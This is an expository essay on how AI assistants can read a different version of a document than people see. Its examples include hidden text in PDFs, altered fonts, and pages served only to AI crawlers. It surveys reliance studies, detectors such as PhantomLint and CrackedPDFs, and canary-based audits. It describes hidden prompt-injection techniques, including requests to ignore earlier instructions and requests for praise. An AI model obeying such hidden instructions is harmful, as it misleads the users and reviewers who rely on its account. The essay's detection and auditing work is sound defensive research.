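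I think the practice is defensible for now if organisers announce it. A conference can tell authors and reviewers that papers may contain hidden marks, and what the marks are for, without revealing the phrases. That would address most of the Connecticut judge's complaint about secret communication and protect authors from suspicion. Some reviewers would look for the marks, but anyone willing to do that could read the paper instead. Authors who ask AI reviewers for praise can't announce it, because the request works only if the human reviewers don't know about it.

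## Whether a reader can rely on an assistant that reads another version

The conference reviewers who submitted planted phrases could have read the papers themselves, but they relied on an AI system's account. Most people who ask an assistant about a document do the same, and often with good reason. The bakery's owner asks about her notice period because she would rather not reread the contract. The case against her relying on the answer has four premises:

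1. People use an assistant's report of a document in place of reading it.
2. They take it to describe the document that they, or other people, would see.
3. The assistant reads another version.
4. The two versions can differ materially without notice to anyone.

If all four hold, she doesn't have the reason she thinks she has for relying on the answer, even when the model reports its input faithfully. The answer may still be right, as when the page and the extracted text both give a notice period of 30 days. But she trusts it because she thinks the assistant has read her contract, and that reason would have seemed just as good to her if the extracted text had given 90 days instead.

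### How often people open the source

The best evidence for the first premise comes from web search. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used software to record the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above many of its results. When an Overview appeared, people clicked on a source it cited in about 1% of visits and on a search result in 8%. When there was no Overview, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits.

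The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, though they can't say that the Overviews caused it. They counted only the first three sources in each Overview, so the 1% may be slightly low. They collected the Overviews in April, by which time some may have changed.

Surveys give higher figures. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That share is low mainly because only 9% used chatbots for news. Among those who did, it was 42%, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists.

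The 42% is the share of people who say they often click, while the 1% is the share of page visits that led to a click. People who get news from chatbots are also unusually interested in news, and they may overstate how often they check.

A British survey suggests that trusting a source can discourage people from checking it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that about a third of users feel no need to click if they completely trust the source. The survey was for a publishers' body, which has an interest in showing that AI takes readers away from its members. The finding is still plausible, and it matters here because a publisher earns trust with the pages people see, while the assistant may have read something else at the same address.

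Citations also seem to reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate its answers. Some answers came with links, and people checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%). People trusted answers with links more, even when the links came from other people's questions. The researchers found the relevant links by putting each finished answer into a search engine and taking the top results, so the chatbot hadn't used those links either.

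Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves monitoring them less. In their data, checking was associated with lower trust, though either may have caused the other.

Low click rates don't prove reliance, because someone who doesn't open a source may have ignored the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested reliance more directly. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen. Half the answers were wrong, and people could look things up. Some participants always checked and others never did, and people still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Each question paid only 10p, so people might take more care over a contract.

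None of these studies covered people using documents they had uploaded themselves. People often ask for a summary of a hundred pages to avoid reading them, so the first premise probably holds there too, although some users will already have read the file.

### What people expect the answer to describe

These studies didn't examine which version of a document people had in mind, but the task usually makes it clear. The bakery's owner wants to know what she and the supplier signed, and a reviewer is supposed to judge the same paper as the other reviewers. When the Reuters Institute asked people about using chatbots for news, a third said they use them to assess whether a source is reliable. That assessment is of little use if it is based on text that the source's readers can't see.

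Some users want an assistant to find what they would miss. Finding small print is consistent with the second premise, because small print is on the page. But a lawyer may want to know whether any names remain under the black boxes in her own filing, and a recruiter may be looking for hidden keywords. A report limited to the visible page would be useless to them.

The second premise is therefore too broad, but the exception doesn't make an assistant reliable if it mixes visible and hidden text. If the lawyer's assistant tells her that the filing names a witness, she needs to know whether the name is visible or covered. Users like her want the assistant to read hidden text, but they also need it to say which text is hidden.

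Whether the third premise holds depends on the product. Gemini's web chat apparently read short PDFs as pictures in March 2026, so its users and the model worked from much the same page. But users can't tell from a model's name whether a product does this. Liu and Ming found that 15 gaps affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers through its programming interface and 19 did in its web chat, while for GPT-5.4 the number fell from 21 to 19. Running a model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem either, since two popular programs for doing so, Ollama and LM Studio, passed on the wrong text for 16 and 17 of the 25 gaps.

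On the fourth premise, the experiments leave little doubt that the versions can differ in important ways, and an assistant that receives only the extracted text often has no sign that they differ. Some assistants have still warned their users. Even a visible record of the assistant's steps may not help the reader spot a difference. In one of Liu and Ming's tests, Kimi's web chat showed that it had used a particular PDF program, but its answer didn't match what that program extracts.

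If an assistant's answers are usually right, that is a good reason to rely on it for ordinary documents, since nobody has shown that material differences are common in them. People rely on lifts and bus timetables in the same way, without knowing how they are produced. The reason is weaker for someone who rarely checks the answers, because she can't know how many were wrong. Her reliance is weakest when a document comes from somebody who would gain from a wrong answer, such as a supplier who wants an exit fee, because a good record with council notices and recipes is little evidence that the assistant will be right about such a document.

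### What opening the source can reveal

The usual advice is to check the cited source, which can reveal when the source doesn't support what the assistant wrote. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which the sources didn't fully support between 50% and 90% of several models' statements. A representation gap is a separate problem, and whether checking the source reveals it depends on how the versions differ.

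| Difference | What the assistant tells the user | What she finds when she opens the source |
|---|---|---|
| The text adds a claim | Leaving the oven contract costs £1,500 | No such fee, so the check works if she looks through the page |
| The text omits a claim | She has no duties besides paying | Nothing looks wrong unless she reads the whole contract and reaches the insurance clause |
| The server sends the machine another page | This swimming pool is the best of three | The price is right and the page looks ordinary, but she can't see the praise that influenced the answer |

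Even the first row could mislead the owner. In a long PDF, she would probably type "1,500" into the viewer's search box, which searches the stored text. It may report a match on a page where she can't see the number, and she might take this as confirmation.

Omissions are harder for a reader to check than claims, because she can follow a citation to the passage that supports a claim, but the answer has no citation for a clause the assistant left out. To rule out an omission, she has to read the document herself, which is what she asked the assistant to do for her.

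In the third row, a reader would notice a false price because the public page shows the real one, but she wouldn't know whether the assistant had misread the page or received a different one. If the assistant's version changed only a recommendation, she might not notice, since every fact she checked could be correct.

She could instead ask a second assistant. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI source tended to get more answers right, while those who used ordinary web search did not. That makes sense for quiz questions, on which chatbots make different mistakes, but two assistants reading the same document may receive the same wrong text. All 11 assistants that LayerX tested passed the same dangerous page as safe. She therefore learns much more if the second assistant disagrees with the first than if it agrees.

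### Four objections

Visible text misleads people too, probably far more often than hidden text does. If a reader never opens the source, a false claim misleads her whether or not it was visible there.

When an error is visible, other people can catch it. If the pool's public page wrongly lists a swim at £3, customers will complain at the desk, and a rival or a journalist may notice. This also helps people who never read the page. But nobody looking at the page would see a false price sent only to machines. The objection is still a fair warning about priorities, because even a perfect match between the page and the text machines receive would not prevent ordinary lies.

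The second objection is that better models will notice the differences. They will notice more of the ones that leave traces in their input, such as invisible characters or a total that doesn't add up. But the PDF and Office tests showed that a more capable model helps little once extraction has removed the evidence. The objection is more convincing for agents that can open the original file, render the page and compare it with the extracted text. This improves what the system reads, but it adds time and expense to every document. If it became routine, the third premise would no longer hold for those systems.

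People also misread documents. A tired owner may see 30 days and remember 60, or skip the insurance clause. Comparing an assistant with a perfect reader would be unfair, and the assistant may well make fewer mistakes than she does on a long contract.

Human mistakes are easier to correct than an extractor's because different people tend to make different ones. If two readers each independently miss a clause one time in twenty, both will miss it only one time in 400. Real readers aren't fully independent, since everyone is prone to skip small grey type. But when an extractor drops a clause, everyone who uses that pipeline misses it, and asking again rarely helps. Two people who disagree about a contract can also point to the same line on the page, which a reader can't do if her assistant read text she has never seen.

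People can also exploit predictable errors. A dishonest supplier can't know which clause the owner will overlook, but he can test a contract on a popular assistant before sending it, to see what the assistant misses.

The last objection is that the fault lies with whoever wrote the document. That is plainly true of the man who hid instructions in his Connecticut court filings, but much less true of a researcher whose typesetting software left out a Unicode table, or a clerk who crossed out an old fee in the normal way. Both produced a page that people could read correctly. Blaming the writer may settle who should apologise or pay after the owner has acted on a false notice period, but it gives her no reason to trust the assistant's next answer.

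### Dividing the responsibility

A reasonable way to divide responsibility is to ask who could know about a difference, who could prevent it, and how hard that would be. Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven AI companies whose services they tested, but they don't assign responsibility to any one company or component. That is sensible, because the same wrong answer can depend on choices made across several of them.

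Authors are responsible for what they hide on purpose, though not every hidden instruction is meant to give its author an advantage. Murray found a book chapter with hidden text that asked AI systems to tell readers which website the information came from. The author may have wanted only credit, but could have asked for it in visible words. People who write ordinary documents have a lighter duty. A baker can't be expected to inspect a Unicode table, but a council that publishes fees for thousands of households could reasonably copy the fee out of its own PDF and check that it pastes correctly.

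Developers of text extractors know what their programs ignore, such as strike-through lines or text boxes, and they should tell the developers who use them. They could also pass on evidence that a word was covered or transparent. But they often don't know how the text will be used. Returning every word, visible or not, suits a search index but may be dangerous for a program that pays invoices.

The companies that offer the assistant should bear the largest share of responsibility, including businesses that build their own on someone else's model. They choose the extractor, decide whether the model gets pictures of the pages, and invite people to ask about documents. They can also keep the file, the extracted text and the answer together, which the user normally can't. Even if a security team can reasonably reject a report like LayerX's, someone in the company still has to deal with wrong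 answers that don't involve a security breach.

Companies could reply that rendering and checking every page is expensive, and that most users want a quick answer about a harmless file. This is a good reason not to check everything equally, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about which pages the model received as images and which only as text, since the company already has that information.

Users should take more care when more is at stake. The owner should read the termination clause before she ends the contract, whatever the assistant told her. But people who checked every answer would lose most of what makes an assistant useful, and few would do it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even then, the students clicked on no more than about 12% of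 any assistant's references. The group was tiny, but the result fits the larger studies.

### What a human approval covers

Many organisations require a person to approve what an AI system proposes. Suppose the bakery uses an agent to pay its bills, and an invoice shows £480 on the page but £4,800 in the extracted text. If the owner sees only the agent's summary, she approves a figure from the text, so her approval is not an independent check of the invoice.

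Opening the invoice may not help the person approving a payment. She sees £480, finds it reasonable and presses "approve", and the agent pays £4,800 because that is the amount it read. Both handled the invoice correctly as they received it. To prevent this, the approval screen has to show the exact amount the agent will pay next to a picture of the page, so that she can compare the two numbers in a few seconds.

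That comparison won't reveal an omission. If the page also says she has already paid a deposit, but the extractor dropped that line, both figures could be £480 and she would still pay too much. Someone has to read the invoice, or at least the parts that could change the amount.

Approval gives even less protection when the system decides what the person gets to see. A recruiter who approves an AI-made shortlist may read every résumé on it carefully. But if an extractor lost an applicant's nursing qualification, the system may already have rejected her, and the recruiter would never open her file. Detecting hidden instructions is important for trust in AI-assisted decisions, as Murray says, but it would not catch this error because the résumé contains no hidden instructions. To find such cases, the recruiter would also have to read some of the rejected résumés as the applicants wrote them.

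## Checking a document by comparing its two versions

Software that has a document's file can render the page, extract the text and compare the two. In the bakery's contract, it could take the sentence about notice from the extracted text, render the part of the page where that sentence appears, run OCR on the image and compare the words. If the extracted text has 90 days and the OCR output has 30, it is worth looking at the page, because either the file contains two versions of the clause or the OCR misread a digit.

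This check doesn't depend on how someone hid the words. White type, transparent type and type beyond the edge of the page all put words in the text that aren't in the picture.

### How PhantomLint works

Murray built the comparison into PhantomLint, an open-source tool from August 2025 that looks for hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages. It uses two algorithms. The first, the OCR consistency test, takes one block of extracted text and does the following:

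1. Find the smallest region of the page that the block occupies.
2. Render that region as an image.
3. Run OCR on the image.
4. List the words in the extracted text that the OCR didn't find.

If the list is empty, the block passes. Otherwise, the listed words are evidence of hidden text.

The region has to be small because the same words may appear elsewhere on the page. Suppose the contract has a hidden "90 days", while the visible page gives the notice period as 30 days and the oven's width as 90 cm. OCR of the whole page would find both "90" and "days", so comparing individual words would miss the hidden phrase. OCR of only the small region around the phrase would not find it, so the comparison would show the mismatch.

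On a web page, PhantomLint gets the position of each text node from a browser. If a node is far off the screen, its picture is empty, so the tool counts all its words as hidden. For PDFs, the tool first enlarges the page and switches on any hidden layers, because its extraction library would otherwise skip some of the text. Murray found that text outside the page's outer boundary could reach ChatGPT even though a common extractor ignored it. A check that misses text the assistant reads can therefore pass a document that misleads the assistant.

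The second algorithm runs the OCR test only on blocks that contain passages resembling an instruction to an AI system. By default, it finds these passages by comparing short stretches of text with a list of ten phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or recommend a paper. It uses embeddings for this, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly. After the OCR test, it reports only the suspicious words that are missing from the picture.

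Selecting passages first saves time, because OCR is slow. It also prevents many false alarms, since OCR mistakes in ordinary sentences don't matter if the tool never tests those sentences. The OCR test then clears instructions that are visible on the page, such as the examples in a paper about prompt injection.

OCR can also read text that a person would miss. The OCR program that PhantomLint uses could read near-white text on a white background, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast regions before running it.

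### What it found and what it would miss

Murray first tested PhantomLint on 26 documents he had made using nine ways of hiding text, and it detected the hidden prompt in all of them. He then collected 119 real documents, mostly résumés and preprints, that contained prompts. PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 113 documents that had one and did not flag the six whose prompts were visible.

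Detecting 113 out of 113 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 96.7%, by the formula used earlier for a service that fails every time. A bigger concern is that he found most of the documents by searching Google for phrases known from hidden prompts. The other 17 came from Lin's list of preprints. PhantomLint's own list contains similar phrases, so it was well suited to catching these documents. Both the search and the tool could have missed a prompt with unusual wording.

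To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on all 3,257 papers then listed as accepted for ICML 2025. It flagged three, all wrongly, a rate of about 0.092%. In two, OCR had failed on non-English letters next to wording that resembled a prompt. In the third, the authors had deliberately used very small type.

PhantomLint found none of the hidden prompts that the organisers had reported in accepted papers. The authors may have removed them from the final versions, or the tool may have missed them.

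Checking each paper took an average of 68 seconds on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. That may be fast enough for a conference with weeks to spare, but it is too slow for someone waiting for an answer about a contract they just uploaded.

The phrase list is the main obstacle to PhantomLint catching the false facts discussed in earlier sections. A hidden exit fee of £1,500 doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so the tool would never run OCR on it. One phrase describes a well-qualified candidate without giving an order, so PhantomLint might catch some hidden boasts in résumés. But it would probably miss hidden lists of skills, which were far more common than instructions in the hireEZ résumés.

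Removing the phrase list would not be enough to catch every kind of difference:

- PhantomLint ignores numbers when it identifies hidden text, so it could still miss "90" in place of "30".
- It looks only for extracted words that are missing from the picture. If an extractor drops the insurance clause, there is no block of text to test.
- It compares words without regard to their order, so it would pass a sentence in which two parties to a contract had swapped places.

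A different comparison could address each of these by including numbers, starting from the page as well as the text, and checking the order of the words. But it would report many more harmless differences. DAISY's comparison of the Canadian inquiry report, for example, found more than 2,000 differences. Checking only prices, dates and words such as "not" would be more practical and cover many of the differences that change an answer.

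### Two checks from 2017

Murray traces the idea of comparing two versions to a tool for detecting cloaking. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) describes a browser extension that compares the page a user receives with the page a search engine's crawler receives. Their server requests the page through Google Translate, so the request comes from a Google address and the website returns the version meant for Google. The extension then compares the two pages on the user's computer, without sending the user's page to anyone.

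Many legitimate pages change from one visit to the next, so the server fetches each page several times to measure how much it normally varies. The system speeds up the comparison by reducing the words and structure of each version to short fingerprints, which are similar if the pages are similar. It detected 97.1% of cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others.

Duan and colleagues used the crawler's version as the reference, because a scammer shows the search engine a harmless page and sends the scam to people. Zychlinski's site did the reverse, showing people the harmless page and sending the harmful one to AI assistants. The same comparison could work for assistants if the user's page is the reference. It would probably miss a single changed price, though, because a fingerprint loose enough to allow ordinary updates will also allow other small differences.

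PhantomLint can't replace this kind of check, because it examines only one file at a time.

Markwood and colleagues proposed the other early check as a defence against their own attack with altered fonts. Their method draws each character used in the document's fonts just once, so OCR has to read 100 to 2,000 characters rather than the 50,000 to 75,000 in a whole paper. It then compares each shape with the letter the file declares for it. OCR can mistake þ, a letter used in Icelandic, for p, so the researchers added a list of look-alikes to avoid false alarms.

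Comparing each character's shape with the character stored in the file is an efficient way to find a visible 5 that is stored as a 6. It can't find ordinary hidden text, because each hidden letter may have the right shape.

### Scanning the file without drawing the page

A checker can instead look for suspicious structures in the file, such as transparent text or a switched-off layer, without rendering it. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a talk by an engineer at a PDF software company, rates this approach as fast and cheap, and rendering with OCR as very slow and very expensive. Another option in the talk is to remove any content that doesn't affect the rendered page. This avoids OCR, but it would also remove the hidden text layer that makes a scan searchable.

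Liu and Ming wrote a scanner of this kind for their 25 gaps. It took under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with over 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same machine. It flagged all 25 of their test files, as expected, since they wrote each rule for one of those gaps. It also flagged five of seven samples from another team's toolkit. It missed instructions in the file's metadata and in zero-width characters, which the rules don't cover.

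This is the scanner that flagged font problems in ordinary academic papers and web PDFs. The table adds its other warnings on the same files. A high-confidence warning means that the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap, not that anyone intended to deceive.

| Type of warning | Web PDFs, any warning | Web PDFs, high confidence | Papers, any warning | Papers, high confidence |
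|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement text and altered Unicode tables | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 0% | 3.08% | 0% |
| Missing letter information | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

The scanner is usable for hidden text, since it would raise only about four high-confidence warnings in 10,000 papers. But its font warnings would affect about 680 of those papers, usually because of typesetting software rather than an attack. The conference committee that accepted the paper on the scanner was concerned that its rules are rigid, so a user can't choose to get fewer alarms by letting it miss more gaps.

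Liu and Ming therefore recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a closer look, not to block them. At the speeds they measured, scanning 10,000 papers would take less than an hour, and rendering the 680 with font warnings and running OCR on them would take about four more. Doing the same for all 10,000 would take over 55 hours. However, a file that uses a trick the scanner has no rule for would never reach the OCR step.

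Some extractors have filters meant to remove hidden text. OpenDataLoader was the only extractor Liu and Ming tested that advertised protection against hidden prompts. Its filter stopped three of their 11 hidden-text gaps: text of almost no size, text squashed to zero height, and text on a switched-off layer. It let through the other eight, including white and fully transparent text. The filter also did nothing about altered Unicode tables, and OpenDataLoader returned the words in the wrong order in two of the three reading-order files.

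A user who knows only that an extractor "filters hidden text" could easily expect more than this. Kimi's filter had a similar weakness and often missed short pieces of hidden text.

### Training a detector on made-up PDFs

Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained a detector on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Their benchmark, CrackedPDFs, was published in July 2026 and contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 original documents. Hidden instructions appear in 9,774 of the PDFs, and the other 19,548 are harmless.

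If the program that inserts hidden instructions also changes something else in the file, a detector can do well on such a collection by learning to recognise that other change. The researchers therefore paired files containing instructions with harmless variants of the same documents. They also kept all versions of each document together in either the training set or the test set, so that a detector couldn't succeed by having memorised the document.

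The table shows results on 2,919 test files. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of altered files the detector caught.

| Detector | What it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 |
| Combined detector | File structure and cleaned extracted text | 0.960 |
| Better of two structure-only models | File structure | 0.651 |
| Hand-written rules | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
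| PromptGuard, an existing classifier for prompt injection | Extracted text | 0.390 |

The word-frequency model's perfect score is the least useful one because the model relied on traces of the program that created the files. That program had put a fixed marker around each hidden instruction so that the researchers could check it was there. These markers and other traces of the program were among the words the model relied on most, but a real attacker wouldn't include them. The researchers had removed the markers from the text they gave the combined detector, so they treat its score of 0.960 as their main result.

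As another check, they randomly shuffled the labels and retrained the combined detector. Its F1 fell to 0.500, which suggests that its original score depended on real differences between the files.

The combined detector missed two of 973 altered files but raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless ones, a rate of 4%. The paired results imply that it flagged about 8% of the matched variants and hardly any of the clean originals. A false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless files the testers include.

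Thienpreecha and Subramanian are cautious about applying their results elsewhere. All the documents were single pages made from fourteen templates, and one program produced all the hidden instructions. The benchmark doesn't include scans or attackers who adapt to the detector. The detector performed much worse on some types of hiding that the researchers had left out of training. For instructions spelled out as in an acrostic, it ranked the altered file above its harmless partner only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

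They argue for inspecting the file before extraction because flattening it into plain text destroys the evidence of where and how the words were drawn. This argument is stronger than the benchmark score. "An exit fee of £1,500 applies" is the same string whether the words were in bold at the top of the contract or fully transparent below the edge of the page. A classifier that receives only the string can judge whether it sounds suspicious, but a sentence about an exit fee doesn't. Software also needs the words' position to run the OCR test, because the position determines which part of the page to draw.

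Using the extracted text, PromptGuard caught only about a quarter of the altered files, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Part of the difference between it and the combined detector may come from training, since only the combined detector was trained on CrackedPDFs. Structure alone also gave poor results. It can show that text is invisible, but many harmless files contain invisible text, so a detector of hidden instructions needs the words as well.

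### Nine false alarms in 10,000 documents

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common hidden prompts are in the documents it checks, as well as on its false-alarm rate. Suppose a company runs PhantomLint on 10,000 documents and it detects every hidden prompt, which is a generous assumption.

If 1% of 10,000 documents contain a hidden prompt, there are 100 true alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.092%, the other 9,900 documents produce about nine false alarms, so 92% of the alarms are correct. If 0.1% contain a hidden prompt, there are ten true alarms and about nine false ones, so just over half are correct, even though the tool's error rates are the same. The share of hireEZ résumés with a hidden instruction is closer to 0.1% than to 1%.

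The table adds the 4% rate from the CrackedPDFs test for comparison.

| Documents with a hidden prompt | True alarms | False alarms at 0.092% | False alarms at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9 | about 400 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 400 |

A person can easily check nineteen alarms, nine of them false, by looking at each flagged passage, which might take a few minutes. But if the company automatically rejected every flagged applicant, nearly half of those it rejected would have done nothing wrong. With 400 false alarms and ten true ones, the person checking might well stop paying attention before reaching the true ones.

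The estimate of nine is also uncertain, because Murray's rate is based on only three false alarms. The method Liu and Ming used for their confidence intervals suggests that the true rate for similar papers could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.27%, or 3 to 27 false alarms in 10,000 documents.

The rate could be outside that range for other kinds of document. Conference papers are mostly in English, and authors usually produce them digitally, with clear type that OCR reads well. Two of Murray's three false alarms came from letters outside the English alphabet, so a collection of Polish or Vietnamese contracts might produce many more. Résumés are full of praise for the candidate, which the phrase list could wrongly flag as a prompt, so the tool would have to rely on OCR more often. Invoices might produce fewer false alarms than machine-learning papers, because they rarely contain anything resembling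 an instruction to an AI system.

Scanned documents are the hardest to check this way. *RaV-IDP* (2026), a paper on checking extracted text, reports an average character error rate of 0.517 on 100 scanned forms, or roughly one error for every two characters. At that error rate, comparing the stored text with a new OCR reading would mostly find OCR mistakes.

Ordinary files also contain invisible text, such as the OCR layers in PDFs from the Internet Archive. Wermelinger calls such text "omnipresent". A hidden layer passes the OCR test if it matches the visible words, but when the layer was itself made by OCR, a match depends on two OCR readings agreeing.

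A company can measure the false-alarm rate on its own files by running the tool on documents it knows to be clean, but it needs many of them. If 300 clean documents produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,800 clean documents with no false alarms.

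## Testing which version a system reads, and what it should guarantee

An assistant's own software can drop a line from a document that passed every check before the document reaches the model. A company can test for this by giving the assistant files when it already knows what the model should read from them. These files contain canaries, which are harmless unique strings. When a canary appears in an answer, it shows which version of the file the system read.

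### Working out the route from the answer

Suppose the bakery's owner uploads a test page that displays the review code LARK-27. The file also stores the characters XQ9 right after the code, hidden by setting their height to zero. She asks the assistant, "What is the review code?" If it answers "LARK-27XQ9", it received the stored text. The answer "LARK-27" is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have read an image of the page or its extractor may have removed the hidden characters.

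A second file can narrow this down. Liu and Ming tested seven PDF loaders for LangChain on both the LARK-27 page and the page that displays "ABC" but has misleading names attached to its three shapes.

| Loader | Text from the LARK-27 page | Text from the ABC page |
|---|---|---|
| pypdf | LARK-27XQ9 | The names of the shapes |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
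| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | The names of the shapes |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

If the owner's assistant answers "LARK-27" and finds nothing on the second page, it behaves like OpenDataLoader. If it answers "LARK-27" and "ABC", it matches none of the seven tools and may well be reading the pages as images.

Liu and Ming report that the two files distinguish all seven loaders. Their table doesn't quite support this, because it lists the same pair of results for PyPDFium2 and PDFMiner. The table shows tidied output, so the two loaders may have differed in a detail it omits.

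The main test used a four-page file that combined four gaps: an altered Unicode table, a three-column page stored in a misleading order, and two fonts with missing information. Each of the 16 programs tested returned a different combination of strings. If each page had only two possible results, four pages could distinguish at most 16 programs, and only if no two programs gave the same combination. The test can distinguish more than that because programs also make different errors.

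### Behaviour without a name

A matching result doesn't prove that the assistant uses the matching program. An untested program might return the same strings, and an update or a later cleaning step can change what a known program appears to do.

Even the correct converter name can mislead people about what a model reads. Liu and colleagues report that Anthropic's published instructions for the Claude app use a converter called pandoc to read Word files. When they ran their own copy of pandoc, it returned the text in a box positioned off the page every time, but Claude Sonnet 5 never reported that text. The bakery's owner loses little by not knowing the converter's name, since she needs to know whether hidden text reaches the model.

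A canary that appears in an answer is strong evidence that the system read it, but a missing one could have been lost at several stages. In a long file, the search step may never have selected the passage. That step is also hard to identify from outside. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) tests a way of recognising the search model inside OpenWebUI, an application for asking questions about uploaded files, and notes that unknown chunk sizes add uncertainty. Using short test files avoids most of these problems.

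Some failures are also rare. Liu and colleagues found three gaps that appeared in only four to six out of a hundred runs of GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API. When they asked the model to repeat the document word for word, the planted value appeared in only a few of the copies, while the surrounding text stayed the same. This suggests that the file processing varied, not the model's answers. If a gap appears in 5% of runs, a test of ten runs would miss it about 60% of the time.

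### The same model by different routes

A user can often reach the same model through its maker's API, another company's cloud service, or a web chat. Each may process files differently, as Liu and Ming found when they tested their 25 PDF gaps through several routes. The table shows how many of the gaps affected the answers in tests that began in March 2026.

| Model | Maker's API | Cloud service | Web chat |
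|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | Not tested | 18 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | Not tested | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | Not tested | 14 |
| Qwen (a different model in web chat) | 17 | Not tested | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | Not tested | 14 |

Neither the API nor the web chat is consistently safer. Azure ignored the same three kinds of hidden text as GPT-5.5 and handled one two-column page correctly, but it still let through most of the altered letters and font errors.

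Changing the model often makes less difference than changing the route. Three Claude models shared the same 15 PDF gaps, and Liu and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 also shared the same 16 of 21 Office gaps in the Claude app. GPT-5.5 removed three of GPT-5.4's PDF gaps but behaved the same as GPT-5.4 on Office files, so an update that fixes one format may leave another unchanged.

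Liu and Ming got their counts for Ollama (16) and LM Studio (17) by inspecting the text each model received. LM Studio also timed out on three other files. Where possible, this is the best test, because it doesn't depend on what the model mentions.

A single product can process documents in several ways. Gemini's web chat began handling documents differently at a length somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. Anthropic has separate rules for files in chats and files in projects, which are folders of reference material. In projects, most formats get text extraction only. A useful audit therefore covers the combinations of product, upload method, file type and length that people use. The bakery may need to test only two or three combinations, but a law firm could need to test dozens and would have to repeat the tests after updates.

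### Canaries on websites

Website owners can run a similar test by giving each visitor a slightly different page. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks for details such as a home town or an employer. The server identified each visitor by the browser or crawler name in the request and the network it came from, then filled the blanks differently for each one. If one crawler received "New York" as the home town and another received "Los Angeles", a chatbot that answered "New York" had probably used the first crawler's copy.

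The researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave and waited two months. In March and April 2026, they asked 22 chatbots about each person or company, and then asked whether the chatbot could find other versions of the site. Eighteen chatbots returned planted details. The exceptions were DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid.

A chatbot might invent a detail that happens to match one shown to a visitor. The sites had an average of 592 distinct visitors each, and the shortest list of possible values had 4,761 entries. A random guess from that list would match some visitor's version about 12% of the time, so one match proves little. The chance of two guesses both matching the same visitor's version is only about 1 in 38,000. The researchers therefore required at least two matches. In the first round, they also discarded 928 of 2,325 apparent matches, mostly because they were numbers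 or values that overlapped with others.

According to the paper's text, 10 of the 18 chatbots returned details that the server had given only to a search engine's crawler. Its tables list 11, including Gemini and Copilot, whose owners run search engines themselves. Claude returned the version served to Brave's crawler, while Grok, Perplexity and Qwen returned versions served to Google's. The requests had come from the networks the researchers expected those crawlers to use, so these chatbots were apparently using search results rather than visiting the sites while posing as crawlers.

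The researchers then took ten sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file, which asks crawlers to stay away. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Search engines and chatbots already had copies, so this doesn't show that the chatbots ignored the request.

A site owner therefore can't tell from the server's log what an assistant read. The swimming pool's manager might see no visit from Claude and still find Claude quoting the pool's prices from Brave's copy. If the pool raises its prices and updates the page, Claude may keep quoting the old ones until Brave crawls the page again.

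A visit in the log isn't proof either. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unguessable codes on their own web pages and asked AI services about them between September and November 2026. After a service had read a page, they asked it for a second code from the same page. A correct answer with no new visit in the log meant the service had kept a copy. The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered from kept copies, even when the second question came from another customer's account.

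OpenAI generally refetched a page after about 30 minutes, but roughly 60% of its answers were still out of date after it fetched the updated page. Anthropic and xAI could keep using an old copy for a day or more. Users who open the live page may therefore see a different price from the one the assistant read, even though nobody hid anything and the extractor worked properly.

Which version a system reads also depends on how someone asks. When Chen and colleagues gave the services an exact address, Anthropic's own fetcher visited the page. When Seiden and colleagues asked by name, Claude returned Brave's copy. These are different tasks, so the two results don't conflict.

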